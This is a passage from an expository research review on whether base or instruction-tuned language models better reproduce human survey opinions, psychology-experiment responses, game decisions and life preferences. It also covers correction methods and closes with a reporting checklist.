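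Base models were prompted to continue an interview, while tuned models were instructed to simulate a participant. When no group was specified, the instruction also told the tuned models to reflect the full range of American opinion, which a single answer can't do. About a fifth of the base models' replies were unusable, and the judge model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample. Reassuringly, a second test that used first-token probabilities instead of a judge found that base Qwen3 models were closer to people than their tuned versions at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

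For a pollster who only wants percentages, the relevant comparison is between each model's best method. The tuned OLMo 3 32B was 0.185 from the public when describing the answers, while its base version was 0.274 away when answering as a person. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, was 0.142 away. A researcher who needs individual replies, such as interview answers to read and code, can't use a table of percentages and has more reason to choose the base model.

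### Questions on which people agree or divide

Tuning may also help on some survey questions and hurt on others. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets covering opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires. They scored 45 models on how well they predicted a group's answers:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P, Q)}{\overline{TV}_{\text{uniform}}}\right)$$

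Here $P$ is the human answer distribution, $Q$ is the model's, and the denominator is the average distance between the human answers and a uniform guess in that dataset. If that average is 0.25, a model whose distance from the human answers is 0.10 scores 60, and one whose distance is 0.35 scores −40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8.

Hu and colleagues then took 13 matched pairs and grouped the questions by the entropy of the human answers, which runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when the options are equally popular. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, tuning lowered the score. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76/24, so base models should do better at 60/40 and tuned models at 95/5.

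One would expect this if tuning concentrates answers on the most common option. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.942, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, and individual questions would follow the pattern less closely.

Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuning lowered the score by 1.74 points by making the model's answers less varied, and raised it by 6.46 points in other ways, probably by making the model better at following instructions. Overall, above about 10 billion parameters, tuned models usually beat their base versions, but smaller ones often did not.

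However, the base models answered through first-token probabilities, while the tuned models described the distribution. The estimate of 6.46 points therefore includes the benefit the tuned models got from a method that suits them. When Hu and colleagues read tuned models through token probabilities, every one they tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero. The best base models averaged between 12 and 16 with that method. If both kinds had used it, many of the tuned models' wins would probably have become losses. The pattern across questions may also come partly from the method, since it could be easier to state that nearly everyone agrees than to assign the right probability to an answer's letter.

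*BehaviorBench* (2026) tested 20 models on 12 behavioural tasks. It similarly found that general-purpose models predicted the population's average answer more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but understated how much people differ.

### Psychology experiments

Opinion surveys usually ask each question once, whereas a psychology experiment may record hundreds of responses from one person. Binz and colleagues collected transcripts from hundreds of experiments in the Psych-201 dataset, which covers 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript contains one participant's whole session. In one experiment, the participant presses one key for real words such as "seaplane" and another for invented ones such as "bunkpunk".

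A model reads the transcript up to each response and receives a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the participant's actual response. The penalty is 0.51 for a probability of 0.6 and 3.0 for a probability of 0.05, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, equivalent to giving every actual response a probability of 21%.

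Tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues express the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average $d$ was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. The main tests used no chat template, but adding one made the instruction-tuned models do worse, so the missing template is unlikely to explain the gap.

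An effect of 0.11 is small by the usual standards. If the penalties followed bell curves with equal spread, a penalty drawn at random from the tuned model would exceed one drawn from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. But $d$ is the difference divided by a standard deviation that includes variation in difficulty between responses, so a tuned model could do slightly worse on every response and still have a small $d$. The figures therefore show a consistent disadvantage but not how much it would matter in a particular study.

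The size of the dataset is also a poor guide to the precision of the results, because Binz and colleagues tested the models only on participants they had set aside, at most 100 from each dataset. That is still a large test, but far smaller than the total number of participants suggests.

The gap between base and tuned models has widened in newer generations. Across four generations of Qwen, the average effect of instruction tuning rose from 0.02 (Qwen2) to 0.04 (Qwen2.5), 0.13 (Qwen3) and 0.16 (Qwen3.5). Binz and colleagues suggest that newer tuning methods push models further from human behaviour. But the base models were also improving, so the gap could have widened even if the tuned models had not changed. These figures also come from a single developer's models.

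Tuning weakened the match with human data in every type of experiment, most of all in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, which includes tasks such as recognising words. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on the language tasks because they are models of language, and that training for correct answers removes the human errors that reasoning experiments record. The largest effects therefore come from tasks unlike those used to study preferences, although Psych-201 also covers risky choices, economic games and moral judgements.

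Lower randomness could have produced these results without changing the models' most likely responses. If people choose A 60% of the time, a model that gives A a probability of 0.60 has an average penalty of 0.67, and one that gives it 0.95 has an average penalty of 1.23. Both models predict A, so they are right equally often. Binz and colleagues therefore also measured how often each model's top choice matched the participant's actual choice. Tuned models did worse on this test too, so tuning must have changed some of the top choices. Lower randomness therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but it may still account for much of the difference in penalties.

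Adding the participant's age, nationality, education and similar details hardly helped either kind of model, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The transcript already contains the participant's earlier responses, which may be more informative than their age. Such details could still help in a survey, where the model has no other information about the participant.

Centaur, a model tuned on people's choices in experiments, predicted such choices better than its base model did, so the disadvantage comes from tuning models to be assistants rather than from tuning in general.

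### Repeated games, single games and lotteries

The largest differences appear in a study of games by Shapira and colleagues, who tested 120 pairs of models on 10,050 human decisions. The decisions came from four kinds of game:

- In *bargaining*, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which usually loses value with each round.
- In *persuasion*, a seller recommends products of varying quality over 20 rounds, and a buyer decides each time whether to trust the recommendation.
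- In *negotiation*, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers.
- The *repeated matrix games* were ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, or of a coordination game.

The people were playing against language models but hadn't been told so for certain. For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules and the game so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to accepting, buying or cooperating. They correlated these probabilities with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They also tested single-round matrix games and lotteries, which are choices between two gambles. For these they correlated the model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each option.

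| Task | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Single-round matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the first four rows, or 9.7 to 1. Tuned models won in the last two rows, by 4.1 to 1 and 2.2 to 1. In bargaining, the advantage changed within a game, with tuned models winning 61 to 32 on first-round decisions and base models winning 82 to 4 on later ones. Tuned models were also ahead in the first round of persuasion and negotiation, but those margins could easily be due to chance.

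Format explains some of the base models' 9.7 to 1 lead, which comes from comparing each model in its usual format. The lead was 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. The result also held for ten wordings of the prompt. The base models did need the prompt to end with an unfinished line of data for them to complete. With a looser ending such as "Answer:", the probability they put on valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

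### How far to trust the win counts

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game allow 480 comparisons, and Shapira and colleagues excluded more than half of them. Besides the 80% minimum for valid answers, they required at least one model in each pair to correlate with people at 0.3 or more. This second rule removes pairs in which neither model predicts people well, but the two models in those pairs also tend to differ least. Without it, base models won 284 to 50, and without either rule they won 380 to 100. Base models therefore win with or without the exclusions, but their ratio of wins to losses falls from 9.7 with both rules to 3.8 with neither.

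The win counts treat small and large differences alike. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.45 with people, and the tuned version −0.03. In the repeated matrix games, Qwen3 14B had a correlation of 0.45 before tuning and 0.44 after. Each counts as one win for the base model. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's median advantage was 0.43 in negotiation, 0.36 in bargaining and 0.11 in the matrix games, so the 81 wins in the matrix games reflect a much weaker effect than the 25 in negotiation. Even the winning models were moderate predictors, and no model reached a correlation of 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation.

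The wins are also not independent. Qwen models, which share much of their training, make up 32 of the 120 pairs and 82 of the base models' 213 wins, and the same pair can count once in each kind of game. The paper puts the probability of getting this result by chance below $10^{-40}$, but that calculation treats every comparison as independent, so it greatly overstates the certainty. Counting model families instead is more cautious and still gives decent evidence. Base models won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest families, which would happen by chance 1 time in 128 if tuning made no difference.

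Shapira and colleagues say that using pairs from the same provider isolates the effect of tuning, but sharing a provider doesn't guarantee that one model came from the other. Their list pairs CodeLlama 7B Instruct with both the ordinary CodeLlama 7B and a version specialised in Python, and does the same at two larger sizes. It also pairs Mistral 7B v0.1 with version 0.2 of the Instruct model, and SeaLLM v2 with SeaLLM v2.5. About six of the 120 pairs are doubtful in this way. Removing them would take at most 24 wins from the base models, which would still lead 189 to 22. These pairs therefore can't explain the overall result, but individually they aren't reliable evidence about tuning.

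The reversals are less secure than the main result. In the detailed results for single-round matrix games, every model's correlation with people lies between −0.13 and 0.16. The stated rule should have excluded all these pairs, yet the paper reports that 71 passed. The table may contain an error, or the win counts may come from a different calculation. Until somebody resolves this, the 4.1 to 1 figure deserves little weight.

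The lottery results don't have this problem, but they depend heavily on the model family. Tuned Llama models beat their base versions in all eight pairs, and for Llama 3.1 8B the correlation with people rose from 0.19 to 0.67. Among the 32 Qwen pairs, the base model had the higher correlation in 21, the tuned model in eight, and three were tied to two decimal places. The large Qwen base models were already good at the task, and Qwen2 72B's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after tuning. So tuning doesn't reliably improve predictions of one-off choices, though it seems to help most when the base model predicts them badly.

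### Which explanation fits the reversals

Tuned models often describe public opinion better than untuned ones, and the tuned Llama models, at least, also do better on lotteries. So general damage to what a model had learned about people is a poor explanation for why tuned models do worse on other tasks.

Lower randomness fits the opinion results well. It would bring a model's answers closer to people's when people agree and further away when they are divided, and it matters less when a model states percentages instead of drawing answers. It can't explain the game results, because sharpening a model's probabilities doesn't change their order. In bargaining, the correlation between Llama 3 70B's probabilities and people's decisions went from 0.35 before tuning to −0.36 after. The tuned model gave higher probabilities of acceptance where people tended to refuse, so tuning must have changed which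 offers it ranked as more likely to be accepted.

Shapira and colleagues propose that tuning shifts models' predictions toward how people ought to behave, so tuned models do well only when people behave that way. People who have played several rounds bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, which raters would not encourage an assistant to do. In a single round, they have less to retaliate against. In support, the researchers report that in single-round games tuned models' predictions correlated at 0.41 with the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62.

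This is the best available explanation of the reversals in the games, because it predicts both when tuning should help and when it should hurt. But "normative" can mean either what people approve of or what game theory prescribes. Raters tend to approve of cooperation and fairness, while the equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once is to betray the other player. A tuned model can't follow both standards in that game, and the study doesn't establish which one the models learned.

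The explanation also doesn't fit the Qwen models' results on lotteries or the large gap in psycholinguistics. The question of whether "bunkpunk" is a word has a correct answer, and people usually give it, so a model that predicts correct behaviour should do well. A simpler explanation for some of the remaining results may be that tuning helps a model understand a question that stands alone. Tuning would then help a weak base model a lot with lotteries and a strong one very little, as the correlations for Llama and Qwen suggest.

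Base models may also be better at continuing a record of one person's behaviour, which resembles their original training. Repeated games and Psych-201 transcripts provide such a record, but single lotteries do not. This could explain why Binz and colleagues found base models ahead in experiments on risky choice, while Shapira and colleagues found tuned models ahead overall on lotteries. But the two studies also used different measures. The one used with Psych-201 penalizes overconfidence, while the other, a correlation, is mostly unaffected by it. A record of behaviour also can't explain why base models are better at answering survey questions as a person, because those prompts give the person's group but none of their earlier answers.

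For now, a large tuned model asked to describe the distribution of answers is the better starting point for estimating percentages. A base model is the better starting point for generating varied individual replies or predicting what a person will do after many earlier decisions. For single choices, the model family seems to matter as much as the tuning, which is a reason to test both the base and tuned versions. All of this evidence comes from models whose developers released a base version, so nobody outside the companies that make the strongest commercial models knows whether the same holds for them.

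An experiment could separate the remaining explanations by giving a matched pair of base and tuned models the same lottery twice, once alone and once after a record of the person's earlier choices, and scoring the two conditions the same way. If base models do better only with the record, their advantage comes from following the individual. If tuned models lose mainly on lotteries where people reject the mathematically better gamble, with or without the record, the normative explanation is stronger. Shapira and colleagues tried removing the dialogue from their games, but at most five pairs passed their exclusion rules, too few to settle the question.

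## Correcting for tuning and reporting what remains

If a comparison suggests that tuning has moved a model's answers away from people's, the researcher can switch to the base model, ask the tuned model to describe the distribution of human answers, train a model on human answers, or use a small human sample to correct the model's estimates. Changing the model or the prompt takes little effort. Training and correction need human data, but they can also reduce errors unrelated to tuning.

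Switching to a base model suits studies that need varied individual replies, but it requires more work on prompts, produces more unusable answers and rules out the strongest commercial models. It may also improve accuracy less than it seems to. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on about 500 Pew questions, measuring the Wasserstein distance between each version's answers and those of 22 groups of Americans. The distance was 0.308 for the chat version and 0.173 for the base version. Switching to the base model would therefore remove a large error, but the result would be barely better than giving every option the same probability, which scored 0.178.

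Asking the tuned model to describe the distribution works with closed models and avoids much of the narrowing, but it gives only percentages. A researcher who wants to know whether people who favour a new railway also oppose a new road needs both answers from the same simulated person.

### Training on human answers

Suh and colleagues also trained models to predict survey answers. They used 3,229 Pew questions from surveys outside the test set, along with the share of each group that chose each option. For each question and group, the training minimises

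$$\sum_i h_i \left(\log h_i - \log m_i\right)$$

with $h_i$ standing for the fraction of the group that chose option $i$, and $m_i$ for the probability that the model gives to that option. The penalty is large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose, so it works against narrowing. Training on the whole distribution matters. When Suh and colleagues trained base Llama 2 7B only on each group's most common answer, its distance fell from 0.173 to 0.163. Training on the full distribution brought it down to 0.106.

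They tested the trained models on the Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

| Llama 2 7B | Pew, before → after training | General Social Survey, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 0.173 → 0.106 | 0.206 → 0.121 |
| Chat version | 0.308 → 0.109 | 0.383 → 0.148 |
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

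Training almost erased the chat version's disadvantage on the Pew questions. On the General Social Survey, the chat version's answers were still clearly further from people's answers than the base version's were. Starting from a base model therefore seems safer when the new questions differ from the training questions, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models. Part of the chat version's initial error came from putting a high probability on a single option letter, an error that training on lettered questions would easily correct.

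Suh and colleagues report that training reduced the distance on the Pew questions by 32% to 46% across four base models, compared with the best alternative method, although the averages they list give 32% to 40%. The models also improved by similar amounts for groups missing from the training data, such as people aged 18 to 29.

Training can improve predictions of behaviour as well as opinions. Centaur was tuned on people's choices in the experiments in Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks it had not seen, its predictions improved by an average effect of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Instruction tuning had worsened other models' predictions by an average of 0.11, so training on human choices can improve predictions more than assistant tuning worsens them, though the two figures come from different models and tasks. The new tasks were still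 psychology experiments, so the result doesn't show that Centaur would predict an opinion poll.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, using a yearly survey of the Baltimore area. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who answered in 2025 by giving GPT-4.1 that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. In July 2026 they registered the model's predictions for 22 questions that the 2025 survey had not included. The 2026 survey had not yet gone out, so the model could not have memorised the results.

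Without extra training, GPT-4.1 ranked the questions fairly well by their average answer, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but less well by how much people's answers varied, at 0.31. Versions trained on the 2025 and 2024 surveys did better on variation, at 0.44 and 0.43, but not on averages, at 0.69 and 0.64. They still underestimated how much people differ. These results would be expected if tuning had narrowed the model's answers and training on human data had partly reversed that. But with only 22 questions, a rise of 0.13 could be due to chance, and the study did not include a base model for comparison, so it can't show that tuning was responsible.

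Most researchers have far less data than this. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked what they could do with a pilot sample of 74 people. They used a 2020 South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about Covid-19, half of them false. Each person's score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. The table shows how well each method predicted the scores of the 1,392 people outside the pilot.

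| Method | Pilot respondents used | Distance between simulated and real scores | Correlation with each person's real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with examples, all claims at once | 5 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with examples, one claim at a time | 5 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Training, model writes its answer | 74 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
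| Training, added layer chooses the answer | 74 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The last two methods trained the same model on the same 74 people and differed only in how the model gave its answer, yet one did best on both measures and the other was among the worst. Researchers who train a model on a pilot therefore need to test it on people outside the pilot, as Choi and colleagues did. Their ranking of the methods might also have been different with another 74 people in the pilot.

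### Correcting an estimate with a human sample

A researcher who only needs an average or a percentage can leave the model as it is and measure its error. Suppose a model predicts the answers of 10,000 people and puts support for a policy at 80%. The researcher picks 200 of the 10,000 at random and asks them. The model had predicted 78% support among these 200, but only 61% of them support the policy. The prediction for this group was 17 points too high, so the researcher subtracts 17 from 80 and gets a corrected estimate of 63%.

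Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe several versions of this correction. A general form is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}_{\text{sample}}$ is the people's average answer, $\bar{f}_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar{f}_{\text{sample}}$ are the model's average predictions for everyone and for the sample, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model gets. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 61 + (80 − 78) = 63. The people's answers set the level, and the model only adjusts for the chance that the sample contains slightly fewer supporters than the population. If the model were 10 points higher for everybody, the estimate would stay the same. The correction therefore works whether the error came from tuning, pretraining or the prompt.

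Most of the uncertainty comes from sampling only 200 people, no matter how many predictions the model makes. Their answers alone would give 61%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.8 points. The model reduces that margin only if it predicts individual answers well enough. If its yes-or-no predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.5, the correction with $\lambda = 1$ has a margin of about 6.4 points. If the correlation is only 0.2, the margin grows to about 8.0 points, and the researcher would get a more precise estimate from the people's answers alone.

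Choosing $\lambda$ to suit the data avoids this loss. When predictions far outnumber people, the best choice makes an estimate from $n$ people about as precise as one from $n/(1-\rho^2)$ people without predictions, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and people's answers. At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 people are equivalent to 267. At 0.2, the average that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, they are equivalent to 208.

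Gains in practice have been modest too. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. Another study, of two large social surveys, gained up to 14%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough people to measure the model's error might be just as happy using those people alone. Often they will be, if they only need a simple percentage. The correction is more attractive when each human answer is expensive and a small gain in precision matters, as in some health research.

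The method also works only if the human sample comes from the same population as the predictions, or if the researcher can reweight it to match. If the 200 people are all students, the correction removes the model's error for students, which may differ from its error for everyone else.

The model must not have trained on the sample either. In Choi and colleagues' survey, the true average rating of the false claims was 2.04 out of 4. After training on the sample, the model that wrote its own answers estimated 1.57, and the correction raised this only to 1.58. A model that has memorised the sample makes almost no errors on it, so the correction is close to zero. A researcher who wants to both train and correct should split the human sample and use different people for each.

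For the untrained models, the correction helped when the original estimate was poor, moving one from 1.77 to 2.12, but it made a good estimate worse, moving it from 2.02 to 2.11. The corrected estimates for all four prompting methods were 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests that they mostly followed the average of the 74 pilot respondents, including its sampling error.

### What a successful check permits

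Many studies compare a model's answers with people's on some questions and then use the model alone on others. Hullman and colleagues argue that this cannot guarantee unbiased results, even if the model did well on the first set. The model's training data may have included those questions but not the new ones. A model can also be accurate on average but make errors that vary with whatever the researcher is studying.

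For example, a model might overestimate support for a policy by 5 points among Democrats and underestimate it by 5 points among Republicans. If the groups are equally large, the errors cancel out in the overall estimate, but the model overstates the gap between the parties by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the resulting regression estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Such errors are a particular risk with tuned models, which roughly doubled the differences between demographic groups in the survey by Grief-Albert and colleagues.

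Hullman and colleagues consider using models for exploration less risky, such as choosing which of many experiments to run with people. Goli and Singh came to a similar view after testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on choices between sooner and later rewards, according to INFORMS's *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses* (2024). The models did not match people's patience, but the models' explanations suggested hypotheses to test with people.

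A model can mislead researchers even when they use it only to choose which experiments to run on people. In a replication of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who ran only the experiments that found an effect in a model would still run many that find none in people.

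### When the developer has not released a base model

Outsiders can't measure what tuning did to a closed model's answers without access to its base version. They can still check whether the answers are good enough to use by repeating questions, randomising the order of the options, trying other versions of the model and comparing the answers with new human data.

Researchers should also compare the model with a simple method that involves no AI. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared two closed Claude models and two Llama chat models with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On US social attitudes, the best result for any model was a tie with the table. On questions from the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The models also exaggerated the importance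 of group membership. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Larger models did not fix either problem. Because all four models were chat models, the study cannot show whether tuning caused them.

### GPT-5.4 and the choice between two lives

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a closed model as a preference proxy in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They wrote 28 short life stories, including one about a folk musician from Tennessee who tours with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis. They randomly varied each character's income, age at death and year of birth, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. A sample of 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer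 for themselves. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs twice, once with an instruction to answer immediately and once with time to reason.

GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's correlation with people was 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, which correspond to agreement of about 66% and 68%.

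This doesn't mean the model understands people better than they understand each other. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice only 74% of the time. People also have different tastes, which favours a model that always gives the majority's answer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering immediately and 92% when reasoning, with standard errors of about 12 points. Narrowing would help a model on this kind of test, so the result gives no reason to trust the spread of its answers.

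The study also ran a harder test, on how much income people would trade for other things. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how strongly longevity and income each affected the choices, then divided the longevity estimate by the income estimate. They did the same for hardship at work. The table shows how far GPT-5.4's valuations were from people's.

| Valuation relative to people's | Immediate answer | After reasoning |
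|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 32% lower | 75% higher |

Only the 126% difference was statistically significant. The others are too uncertain to show that the model's valuations match people's; the 44% difference, for example, has a standard error of 24 points. A good result for one model is also little evidence about the next version, because results varied widely across the six other OpenAI models the study tried. Their valuations of longevity ranged from 72% too low for GPT-4o mini to 42% too high for o3. GPT-4o came closest, at 5% too low, although it predicted individual choices less well than GPT-5.4.

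Giving GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children barely changed how well it predicted their choices. Adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes slightly improved the predictions when the model answered immediately and slightly worsened them when it reasoned first. The model changed its choices in response to these details, but the changes didn't bring them meaningfully closer to the person's own.

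Abdel Haq and colleagues questioned the model before publishing the survey results, so it could not have copied them. It could still have drawn on earlier research into how people value longer lives. It might also have picked whichever story sounded more pleasant, but that wouldn't easily explain why its choices changed when income and longevity varied within the same story.

They did not try to rule out tuning as an explanation for the model's choices. They used only instruction-tuned models, because a base model might not answer a two-way choice consistently, and left the role of post-training to future research. GPT-5.4's choices could therefore come from human writing, from raters or from both, and we can't tell which from its agreement with people.

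The reason for leaving out base models is weaker than it looks. To get immediate answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues began the model's reply with "I prefer the life of the person in Option" and let it add a letter. Base models are well suited to completing unfinished sentences like this, and Shapira and colleagues got usable choices from many of them with a similar approach. Someone could give the same stories to an open base model and its tuned version. If the base model predicted people's choices as well as the tuned one, tuning would be unnecessary for this ability, at least in that family. GPT-5.4 would remain untested, but it would be less plausible that raters taught it these preferences.

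### A reporting checklist

If a study reports the following details, readers can judge how much of its results tuning might explain. The last column applies the checklist to the life-story study.

| Item | What to report | The GPT-5.4 study |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version | Dated version, settings and when the model answered | gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, with a temperature of 1 |
| Known tuning | Each stage the developer has described, or a statement that the details are undisclosed | Instruction-tuned, with no breakdown of the stages |
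| Comparison model | The base model or checkpoint, and any other way it differs | Six other OpenAI models, all tuned |
| Format | The full prompt, including any chat template, and changes between models | Chat messages telling the model that it is an adult American, followed by two labelled stories |
| Method of reading answers | Token probabilities or written text, option orders, and the share of refusals and unusable replies | A single letter, or a final choice after reasoning |
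| Human benchmark | Who answered, how many, how consistent they were, and whether the results were already public | 29,748 choices by 2,907 weighted US respondents, unpublished at the time |
| Claim the design supports | The population, the type of question and the quantity that the study tested | GPT-5.4 can often predict which of two lives most American adults would choose; the effect of tuning is unknown |
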